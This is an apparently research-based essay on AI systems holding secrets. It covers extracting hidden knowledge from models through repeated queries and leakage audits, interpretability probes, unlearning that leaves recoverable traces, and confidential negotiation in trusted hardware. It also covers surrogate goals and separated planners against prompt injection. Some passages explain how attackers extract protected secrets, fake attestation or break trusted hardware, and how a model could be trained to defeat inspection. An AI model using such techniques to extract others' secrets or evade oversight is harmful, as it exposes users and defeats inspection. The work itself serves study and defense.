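Suppose that exposure of a secret would cause someone a loss of 1,000. They think there is a 50% chance that a certain witness knows it, and a 10% chance that a witness who knows it will talk. Removing the witness prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50, so they gain by doing it if they lose less than 50 in the process. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the witness can feel pain or fear, so it also gives an attacker a reason to silence an AI system that has read a file containing the secret. The attacker might delete the system, shut it down or retrain it.

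Silencing an AI may have very different consequences from silencing a person, however. Killing a doctor is murder, while an operator who resets or retrains its own model is doing routine maintenance. Outsiders would have to break into the operator's computers and then reach every copy of the model that has the secret, so copies offer some protection against silencing as long as the attacker knows about them.

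An attacker acts on what he believes a person knows, even if he is wrong. Bostrom gives the example of women in early modern Europe, whose alleged knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have put them at greater risk of witchcraft accusations. He also cites the Khmer Rouge, who marked Cambodia's whole intellectual class for extermination, though he cautions that dangerous knowledge is at most one cause of such an episode.

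Chinese developers already train models to keep quiet about what they know of politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects, ten times each. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts, and counted a fact as revealed if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. One model revealed 26% of the facts. After further training in general honesty, which taught it nothing about these subjects, it revealed 73%. The developers had changed what the model would say, but a questioner could still extract much of what it knew.

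### Questioning a person

A questioner's threats can work on any agent that has something to lose. With people, a questioner can also rely on exhaustion. People find it harder to resist the longer and more often police question them, according to *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions.

Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, tested why this happens. In the first of their two experiments, 154 students answered questions about their past misdeeds. In one group, each denial led to 32 repetitive follow-up questions, and students were told that too many admissions would lead to a meeting with a police officer. The researchers then timed how long the students kept working on anagrams that had no solution. Together, the experiments suggested that repeatedly weighing immediate relief against later trouble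 weakens self-control, with or without fatigue. The pull toward immediate relief is the same present bias that makes temptation hard to resist. However, giving up on an anagram is only an indirect sign that someone would confess.

Exhaustion can also lead people who have nothing to reveal to confess falsely. Heemskerk and colleagues cite an analysis of 125 proven false confessions, in which 84% came from interrogations of more than six hours and the average interrogation lasted 16 hours. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes an experiment in which sleep-deprived people were about five times as likely to sign a false confession.

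People have some protection from questioning because it also burdens the questioner. In *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, Baliga and Ely (2016) modeled a questioner who does not know whether a suspect has any information. Torture has drawbacks for the questioner, such as moral revulsion, the risk of prosecution, or time that interrogators could spend on someone else. Each round of silence makes it more likely that the suspect knows nothing, until continuing is no longer worthwhile. Baliga and Ely proved that the number of rounds has an upper limit that does not depend on how valuable the secret is.

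In this model, an informed suspect has two reasons to stay silent. Silence may end the questioning, and revealing something proves that the suspect is worth pressing for more. An uninformed suspect has nothing true to reveal and suffers until the questioner gives up.

### Asking a model 300 times

A language model does not get tired, but a long, hostile conversation may still change its behavior, as repeated rejection changed Gemma's. A reset removes the conversation, but it does not remove a secret stored in the weights or in instructions that the operator loads at the start of every run.

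A model that is reset after each attempt to extract a secret has no memory of the earlier attempts, while the questioner remembers them all. The model therefore can't learn to recognize a trick from repeated attempts, as a prisoner might after hearing it 20 times.

Suppose a model discloses its secret in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

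1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

To keep the total risk of disclosure over 300 attempts to 5%, the model could reveal the secret in only about 1 attempt in 5,800. Refusing 99% of the time would be impressive for a person who faced a few interrogations, but it protects a model poorly because anyone can question it repeatedly.

The low cost of each attempt matters as much as the reset. Suppose a questioner thinks there is a 50% chance that a prisoner knows a secret worth 100. Each session costs 5 and has a 20% chance of success if the prisoner knows the secret. After five failed sessions, the chance that the prisoner knows it has fallen to about 25%. Another session would be worth slightly less than it costs, so the questioner stops. A prisoner who knows the secret has a 33% chance of getting through all five sessions without revealing it.

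Now suppose the questioner has the same suspicion about a model. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and costs 0.01. Continuing is worthwhile for about 460 attempts, and a model that knows the secret has a 99% chance of revealing it within that many. Each attempt is one-twentieth as likely to succeed on the model as on the prisoner, but the model is far more likely to reveal the secret eventually.

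Copies make this worse for the model. A questioner can ask each of 300 copies one question at the same time, and a single disclosure reveals the secret they all hold. A questioner who obtains the weights can also run copies on private computers, outside the operator's limits, and examine their internal activity. Resets and copies help the questioner here, although people often cite them as protections for AI systems.

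### When the attempts are not independent

The 95% figure holds only if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Some systems always give the same answer to the same question, so asking 300 times achieves no more than asking once.

A 1% average can also hide large differences between secrets. Suppose half of all secrets have a 2% chance of coming out on each attempt, while the model never reveals the other half. The average is still 1%, but 300 attempts would extract a randomly chosen secret only about 50% of the time. Casademunt and colleagues note that their models always refused some questions, which they mostly left out of the test.

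Experiments with repeated attempts show the effect of such differences. If every task had the same chance of success, the share still unsolved would shrink by a constant proportion with each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses results on mathematics problems and on attempts to get around models' safeguards, in which the average success rate across many tasks approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law. A formula based on the average chance therefore overestimates how quickly repeated attempts would extract the hardest secrets.

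It can also be too optimistic, because a questioner who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the next attempt. But an operator can watch for repeated questioning and block the user. If it does so after 20 attempts, the chance of disclosure in the original example falls from 95% to 18%. The reset model has no record of the attempts, so the operator needs to keep its own.

The questioner also has to recognize the truth. Models make things up, just as people under torture do, and 300 attempts might produce three true answers among many false ones. A password is easy to check by trying it. When an answer is hard to check, the questioner can look for agreement among many answers, as Casademunt and colleagues did with their ten. This fails if the model has learned to repeat the same lie.

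### What researchers have recovered

Language models often disclose secrets that their operators have told them to protect. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models by having an AI agent try to extract a protected string from each. 296 models revealed the string and 50 never did, though those 50 might not withstand other attempts.

In that audit, the secret was in the models' instructions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied secrets that models learn in training. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an encoded instruction that it was not supposed to reveal. A third tailored its answers to the user's gender, which it claimed not to know. A smaller model then tried to work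 out each secret, with help from various methods.

Some of these methods used only the model's input and output text, while others used its internal activity. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best text-only methods recovered the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Examining internal activity also helped in these two cases, but less. Almost every method failed to recover the secret word, but combining methods worked better.

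Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results of internal examination to the fact that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little trace of the secret to find. Internal examination helped more when the models used their secrets to answer ordinary questions. The experiment was fairly easy for the questioner, who knew what kind of secret to look for and had a 50% chance of guessing the gender correctly.

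Newer work has made it easier to examine a model's internals. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested a tool on 20 of the secret-word models that Cywiński and colleagues released. The tool had no training for the task, but it did roughly as well as one trained to report what a model is representing internally.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its ordinary answers carry some information about the secret. An AI adversary trained to exploit this recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A questioner can therefore make progress even if the model never discloses the secret outright, so the chance of outright disclosure per attempt understates the danger.

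### Convincing others that there is no secret

The surest defense is not to have the secret, which is why organizations have need-to-know rules. But ignorance protects a person only if others know about it, since it won't stop a questioner who thinks the person is lying.

A model that keeps revealing nothing can sometimes convince questioners that it has no secret. If a questioner begins with a 50% suspicion and expects a model that knows the secret to reveal it in 1% of attempts, 300 failed attempts reduce the suspicion to about 5%. But suppose the questioner thinks that half of the models that know such a secret would never reveal it, and the other half would reveal it in 2% of attempts. The same 300 failures then reduce the suspicion only to about 33%. As models get better at keeping secrets, it becomes harder for a model without one to convince questioners of that by revealing nothing.

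A model's internal activity could provide better evidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to it. In the adapted test, a model is given a question with several possible answers, and its internal activity is used to identify which one it recognizes as correct. When eight models deliberately answered wrongly, the test identified the answer they were hiding 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models could not answer, its accuracy was 28% to 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

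After developers used further training to remove the knowledge, the test's accuracy fell to about the level for things the model had never known. The test could therefore help show that a model lacks knowledge rather than withholding it, which the model's answers alone cannot show. However, a developer can train a model to defeat the test, so a suspicious questioner would also need to know how the developer trained it. The test also works only if the questioner's list of possible answers already includes the true one.

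An owner whose model has no secret could invite such an inspection. But if these owners usually agreed to inspections, refusing one would suggest that the model had a secret. An owner might refuse for other reasons, such as protecting the weights from theft, so a model with no secret could remain a target.

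## Forgetting what was shown: AI negotiators that delete failed deals

The owner of a secret may want to sell it instead of hiding it. Buyers want to see the secret before they pay, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Kenneth Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and economists now call it Arrow's disclosure paradox.

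People can't escape the paradox by forgetting, because nobody can unlearn an idea on request. An AI system can delete what it has read, so in principle it could inspect an idea and delete it if it decided not to buy. It would be hard to prove to the seller that it had done so.

### Why the buyer loses too

Suppose an invention is worth 100 if a large company develops it, but the inventor would make only 40 by developing it alone. A price of 70 would split the gain of 60 equally.

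| What happens | Inventor gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor shows nothing | 40 | 0 |
| The inventor shows it and the company pays 70 | 70 | 30 |
| The inventor shows it and the company takes it unpaid | 0 | 100 |

After seeing the invention, the company does better by taking it without paying. The inventor foresees this and shows nothing, so each ends up with 30 less than the deal would have given them. The company loses its 30 because it would remember the invention. If it could prove that it would forget the invention unless it paid, then after looking it would get 30 by paying and 0 by not paying, so it would pay.

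Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because the inventor reacts to what the company would learn. Even an honest company can lose the deal. If the inventor thinks the company will pay with probability h, showing the invention is worth 70h to the inventor, which is more than 40 only if h is above 57%. So a company that would certainly pay still loses the deal if the inventor puts the chance at 50%.

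Legal protection helps, but Arrow argued that it can never be complete, because using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees take what they know to other firms. A non-disclosure agreement protects the inventor only if a court can establish that the company broke it. If the inventor has a 30% chance of winning damages of 100, the company keeps 70 on average by taking the invention, and the inventor is still better off showing nothing. Signing also exposes an honest company to lawsuits.

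The company could instead buy the invention unseen. Arrow noted that a buyer might then rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the company, and each inventor could make 40% of that value without the company. At a price of 45, every inventor gains by selling, and the company gains on average because the average invention is worth 50. But if the company buys without looking, anyone can offer it a worthless idea. Once there is more than one worthless offer for every four real inventions, the company loses money on average at any price. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how such a market can collapse when owners of the best information leave because the price is too low for them, which lowers the average quality and then the price.

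### How two agents can delete a failed deal

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in which two AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. This is hardware that runs a program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program it runs.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain the chipmaker AMD's version in *AMD SEV-SNP*. On an ordinary cloud computer, the software that manages the machine can read all of the customers' memory. AMD's hardware encrypts a customer's memory with a key that the managing software never has, and it detects tampering. A separate security processor computes a fingerprint of the program as first loaded and signs a report containing it. Outsiders can then check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they expected, a process called attestation.

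The negotiation then has five steps:

1. The inventor and the company agree to use the environment. If either refuses, the inventor shows nothing.
2. The inventor gives one agent the invention, and the company gives the other a budget.
3. Inside the environment, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the company's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. Each agent accepts the deal or exits.
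5. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the company and the payment to the inventor. If either exits, or time runs out, it deletes the session.

In the example, the company's agent can now pay 70 for an invention worth 100 or leave with nothing. It can't take the invention for free, and the inventor still has something worth 40 if the talks fail. Stephenson and colleagues proved that, with perfect agents and sufficiently secure hardware, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale. The price is θ times the invention's value, where

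θ = (1 + α₀)/2

and α₀ is the share of the value that the inventor could make alone. In the example α₀ is 0.4, so θ is 0.7.

The deletion is provable in a limited sense. Before the inventor hands anything over, both sides can check that the program will release either a completed deal or nothing, but nobody can search the world and show that no copies exist.

Even a failed deal reveals a little, because the company learns that its agent saw the invention and did not buy it. The company could learn more by sending its agent in repeatedly with different instructions, such as to buy only if the method uses no platinum. The inventor therefore needs to limit the number of sessions or approve the instructions given to the company's agent.

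A seller can also reveal less by using cryptography to prove that an invention has some property without showing how it works. But the buyer has to ask about the right properties. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds with little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. Proving that something is possible can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have helped rival programs. An agent that sees the whole invention can work out what to ask, and it deletes the answers if there is no deal.

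### When the agents make mistakes

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes Project Deal, in which about seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then authorized the agents to negotiate for them. Such agents can misjudge a price, so Stephenson and colleagues also modeled a buyer's agent whose offers are too high or too low by a random amount.

The inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so the company loses only the deal, and the budget limits how much the company can overpay when an offer is too high. Suppose inventions are worth between 0 and 100 and the correct price is 60% of the value. Without a budget, the company loses money on average once the errors can exceed 40 in either direction. With a budget of 60, the correct price of the best invention, the company can tolerate errors of up to 60.

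A budget doesn't always help this much. If the correct price is 70% of the value, as in the earlier example, the same calculation gives limits of 30 without a budget and about 36 with one. The model also assumes random errors. An inventor who found a reliable way to talk the company's agent into overpaying could take the whole budget every time.

### Other uses of a bad memory

Schlegel and Sun studied the value of forgetting more generally. Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, which means players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun let players take an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. Players who take it remember doing so, and others can see that they took it.

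One example, which they credit to Wei Dai, shows that remembering can hurt a seller even when nobody fears theft. A pharmacist offers the same customer one dose of a drug on each of two days. The customer's maximum price per dose is the same on both days, and the pharmacist knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A pharmacist with a normal memory charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, the pharmacist charges 0.6 on the second day, and otherwise 0.3 again. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if a dose is worth at least 0.6 to him. The pharmacist's average revenue is

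0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

If the customer knows that the pharmacist will forget him overnight, he has no reason to hold back. The pharmacist then charges 0.5 each day and sells half the time, earning an average of 0.5 over the two days. The pharmacist earns the extra 0.05 only if the customer knows about the forgetting, since he would otherwise hold back as before.

Sometimes forgetting helps only if everyone does it. In another example, a gang extorts a different business each day. The owners fear it may be the reckless kind that kills anyone who offers too little. Even a gang that would prefer a small payment to a murder has a reason to kill an owner who offers little, because later victims will hear about it and pay more. An owner who forgets the earlier murders is no safer, since the gang still wants to frighten the others. But if the gang can see that all the owners have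 forgotten, it has no reputation to protect and accepts small payments. This works only if the owners think the gang is unlikely to be reckless.

A firm could erase the record of earlier threats from all its AI agents at once, which a town full of people could not do. The firm would still have to convince the extortionist that the record was gone.

Sellers may benefit from forgetting too. Schlegel and Sun imagine a spy who sells a list of names and then takes the pill to forget it, so the buyer needn't worry that the spy will sell it again. An inventor who keeps a copy can't offer the same assurance, even if the inventor's agent deletes all the information it had.

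### Whether language models use the protection

An inventor's agent has to be willing to show the invention, but language models don't reliably disclose information when they have reason to. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, first tested the idea in an app that matched people using their private profiles, but the profiles varied too much to score the results reliably. They then used the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate over alliances and planned moves. They expected confidential talks to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones than under ordinary negotiation, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

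Bottazzi and Park suspected the models had not recognized that the talks were secure. Alternatively, secret talks may have built less trust because a failed negotiation left no record of who had been cooperative.

They then tested directly how models respond to evidence of security. Ten models each played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked for the technical details. The test used ten inventions and four versions of the prompt, and each combination of model, invention and prompt ran five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

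| Evidence about the environment | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| The prompt says there is no protection | 0.30 |
| The prompt says the agent is in a trusted execution environment | 0.45 |
| The prompt says so, and an attestation check passes | 0.47 |
| The prompt says so, but the check fails | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim of protection raised disclosure by 0.14, and a passed check added an average of only 0.02 more. The effect of a passed check varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. After a failed check, all ten disclosed less than when the prompt said there was no protection.

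The results measure trust imperfectly. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a passed check disclosed nothing, and it is unclear from the scores whether the model distrusted the check or was waiting for the buyer's next message. Each run covered only one reply, but a good negotiator might reveal details gradually. The newest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

The response to the unsupported claim is more worrying, because the claim was false. Bottazzi and Park ran the experiment on ordinary computers, and the check returned an invented result. A language model can't inspect the machine it runs on, so all its evidence about the machine arrives as text, which a dishonest host can fake. In a safer design, ordinary software on the inventor's own computer would run the check and send the invention only after attestation succeeded. The agent could then simply be instructed to disclose,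 and would not need to judge the hardware.

### Hidden copies and broken hardware

Without special hardware, a company could promise to delete a session but secretly record it, or run a second copy of its agent and delete only the copy the inventor knew about. Information can also survive by accident. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches, long-term memories and the records of software tools among the places where it may remain.

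Ordinary chat services offer much weaker assurances. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *What should AI forget?* that a temporary chat keeps a conversation out of an assistant's lasting memory, but users must choose it before the conversation starts. Users also often misunderstand what deleting their data does.

Attestation can rule out a hidden copy only if someone has read the program and understood it. Asad and colleagues point out that the fingerprint shows which program is running, but not what the program does. If the program contains a secret way to send the invention out, the hardware will still correctly report that this program is running. An inventor who can't judge the code therefore has to trust an expert to do it.

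The hardware can also fail. Researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, it can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. It can also obtain keys that let an attacker run AI programs without the protection Nvidia's hardware is supposed to provide. With such keys, a company could convince an inventor that the invention was going into a sealed environment, but read it on an ordinary machine.

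TEE.fail requires physical access to the computer. AMD explicitly excludes physical attacks from what its design protects against, so the company that wants the invention should not house the machine. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. For those chips, keeping the buyer away from the machine is not enough.

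Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a very valuable secret among several hardware providers. In their example, three of five providers would have to collude to recover it. They assume that colluders have a 4.4% chance of being caught and that each would then lose $7.5 billion. If the secret is worth $1 billion, each of three colluders gains about $0.32 billion on average and loses about $0.33 billion, so collusion doesn't quite pay. The highest value at which collusion doesn't pay depends heavily on the chance of detection, and falls to about $0.23 billion if that chance is 1%. The calculation covers only dishonest providers, not outsiders who break into the hardware.

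### Why weights are harder to clear

All of this assumes that the invention stays in the agent's context. If the company trains a model on the negotiation, the invention may enter the weights, and deleting the transcript will not remove it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, ideally leaving it like a model trained from scratch without the material. Retraining a large model from scratch after every failed deal would be impractical.

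Unlearning methods that need less computation often stop a model from stating a fact without removing it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models that had undergone one of eight unlearning methods. The facts to be forgotten were about fictional authors, so the researchers could compare each model with one that had never read about those authors. They used questions that the unlearned models no longer answered with the forgotten facts, and checked whether those facts still appeared in the models' internal activity. In 85% of the unlearned models, the facts appeared more often than in the model that had never learned them. The figure ranged from 46% for the best method to 100% for the two worst.

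Such traces make the knowledge easier to restore. Song and colleagues trained unlearned models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with stronger traces generally recovered more quickly, but the traces did not predict which facts would return. Training models to score well on the internal test improved their scores by hiding the knowledge from the test, but later recovery increased.

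Other work points the same way:

- *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten information returned after 75 steps of training on a small part of it.
- *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found that the knowledge remained highly vulnerable to recovery.
- *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment on hazardous biology in which researchers restored a model's accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing its weights.
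- Song and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zhang and colleagues, who recovered much of the forgotten knowledge merely by storing the weights less precisely.

Making a fact hard to retrieve may be useful in a public chatbot, even if the fact is still in the model. It protects an inventor much less, because the company would have both the model and a motive to recover the invention. These experiments don't show how much a model would retain from training once on a single transcript. But the inventor can't verify that the model has retained nothing, so the negotiating program should prevent the session from ever being used for training.

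### Making the same mistake again

An agent that forgets a failed deal also loses whatever it learned from the failure. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses whether to continue or exit up to three times. It gets 10 if it exits on the third occasion, 1 if it never exits, and nothing if it exits earlier. If it remembers its earlier choices, it continues twice, then exits and gets 10.

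Without a memory, the agent can't tell which occasion it is facing, so it has to use the same probability of continuing, c, each time. Its expected payoff is

10c²(1 − c) + c³

The best it can do is continue about 74% of the time, which gives it only about 1.83. Better reasoning would not help, because the information it needs is gone.

The company's agent might correctly reject an invention after finding a hidden flaw. The inventor could then resubmit it to fresh agents with no record of the flaw until one missed it. The inventor would remember every attempt, like someone who repeatedly questions a model that is reset each time.

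The program could keep a fingerprint of each rejected invention and refuse to consider an exact duplicate. The fingerprint would reveal very little, but changing one word would produce a different one. Keeping a description of the flaw instead would be harder to evade, but it might also reveal to the company how the invention works. The two sides therefore have to agree before the session on what the company may remember if the deal fails.

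## Deciding in a separate context that lacks the hazardous fact

An AI negotiator that deletes its record of a failed deal has already read the invention by then. An operator can instead divide the work, so that one run of a model handles the hazardous fact and another run, which never receives it, makes the decision. This requires only a second context, whereas a person would need a trusted friend to read the information for them.

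### Making an agent care about a harmless threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* applies this idea to threats. In its main example, an AI agent makes business decisions for Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

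A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent to draw threats away from the things he values. For example, the agent could consider it just as bad for Alice to burn $100 of her own money as to spend $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

In the earlier threat game, the threatener demands 30, and carrying out the threat costs the threatener 5 and the target 100. Suppose the target's agent gives in half the time and the threatener always carries out the threat when refused. On average, the target loses 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 65, and the threatener gains 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5. If the threatener instead threatens to burn 5, and the agent still gives in half the time, the threatener still gains 12.5, but the target loses only 0.5 × 30 = 15.

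Unlike a policy of always refusing, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt the threatener, but it also doesn't reduce how often the target gives in. For the goal to work, Alice has to believe that the agent really has it. Even then, she gains as much from a harmful threat as from one against the surrogate goal, so she might still choose the harmful one. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to harmful threats, but this would also change how the agent responds to a threatener who has never noticed the surrogate goal.

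### Why the deciding model should not know

The method fails if the agent treats the harmless threat as harmless. If the agent in the example always refused it, the threatener would lose 5 each time and would go back to threatening a loss of 100. Bob is therefore better off if the model that decides doesn't have the information that nobody will get hurt, even though it is true, relevant and free to obtain.

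Bob could explain the plan to the model and tell it to respond as if the threat were harmful. The researchers saw two problems with this. A model that knows its user is safe may be less inclined to give in to the threat. And because language models continue the text they are given, an explanation of surrogate goals might make the model reason in the style of a game theory paper.

Other experiments confirm that models have trouble disregarding information in their input. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in 480 short scenes. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model's input included the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knew. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could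 subtract lucky guesses.

Eleven open-weight models used what was said in speech their characters could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would produce. For speech the characters could not hear, the difference was 72 points. When asked directly, most of the models could correctly say what the character perceived. The hidden facts also affected the characters' decisions. In four models, changing the hidden location from B to A made characters 49 to 63 points more likely to search A.

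Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, so newer and stronger models may be able to ignore a fact on request. But changes to the input format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. When Zhang gave the open-weight models only what the character could observe, their average rate fell from about 61 points to zero, and they still used the facts their characters were allowed to know.

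A separate context can't remove what a model learned in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023. The models forecast events from before their training ended much better than later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. Models trained to reason at length retained more of it, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the 2023 cutoff.

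### Three contexts for one threat

The surrogate goal researchers divided the task into three steps, each with its own context:

1. Detection: the model reads the message and decides whether someone is threatening to burn their own money.
2. Translation: if so, the model rewrites the message so that the threatener makes an ordinary, harmful threat at the same cost. Everything else stays the same.
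3. Response: the model receives the rewritten message, with no mention of surrogate goals, and decides whether to give in. If the detection step found no threat to burn money, the model receives the original message.

If detection and translation work perfectly, the system responds to the harmless threat exactly as it would to the harmful one. The model making the decision then has a false belief about what Alice has threatened, which goes further than ignorance. This causes no problem as long as the model can only give in or refuse. If it could also write to the police or buy advertisements to counter Alice's, it would be responding to a threat she never made, and the system would have to translate its response back.

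The researchers tested the method on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and people then checked and corrected. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumors about him, and in another it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading them would cost. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore.

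Some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made it trivial to treat harmful and harmless threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. To get a sensible baseline, the researchers added the instructions, described earlier, on which threats to take seriously. They then sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the system gave in to the money-burning threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the harmful one.

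They compared the three contexts against a single prompt explaining the surrogate goal and against fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired responses. They also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because an agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste effort on saving banknotes. The percentages in the table are approximate average changes in how likely the model was to save the money.

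| Method | Match between responses to harmless and harmful threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three contexts | Close second | 1% to 5% |

The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions. The three contexts had little or no effect on these scores, because ordinary questions reach the model unchanged.

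These results don't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the fact. Splitting the task into easier steps could have helped by itself, and the researchers did not report a version with all three steps in one context. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on harmless threats even though it received them untranslated, so training can sometimes work in place of hiding the fact, though with more side effects.

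The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also old, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 scenarios. A current model might follow the single prompt much better. It might also be more likely to suspect that someone had rewritten the threat, which would weaken the three-step method.

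No threateners took part in the experiment, so it is unknown whether they would switch to burning money. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

### Changing the payoffs instead

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, the type of change to bargaining that DiGiovanni proposes to make crashes less harmful. Some other kinds work even if every agent knows exactly what has changed. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. If the drivers crash, each loses 9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver also has a third option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. Swerving is always better for the second driver than conceding,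 so the second driver never concedes.

The drivers can agree to replace each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then costs each of them only 2, and if both swerve, each gets 4. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other still gets 5. In both games, a driver should go straight only if the probability that the other will go straight is below 1/6, so knowing about the change gives neither driver a reason to act differently. In the earlier example of safe Pareto improvements, by contrast, reducing only the loss from a crash made going straight more attractive.

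The drivers first choose their moves in the new game, then take the corresponding action in the real one. If only the second driver swerves in the new game, the second driver concedes in the real game and the first pays 3 of the 8. If neither swerves, a lottery makes them crash in the real game with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve. The drivers need binding commitments and a way to make payments.

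They also need some value that the original game would have wasted, here the 8 from conceding. In ordinary chicken, every outcome except a crash already gives the highest possible total payoff, so there is no wasted value to use for an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party willing to bet on the result could make an improvement possible in almost any game where the total payoff varies. Without such help, an agent may have to be kept ignorant of the reduced danger, or trained to ignore it.

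### Planners that never see the page

Engineers have developed a similar separation to protect AI agents from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model reads untrusted data but has no access to tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every action. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a set of tests called AgentDojo, while completing a comparable share of tasks.

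These designs guard against hostile text rather than true information. A planner that can't read a web page avoids any hidden instructions, but it also has the drawback of missing the page's true statements. The designs are still useful evidence here because they show how much worse an agent does when it decides without seeing some of the information.

The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the separated version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

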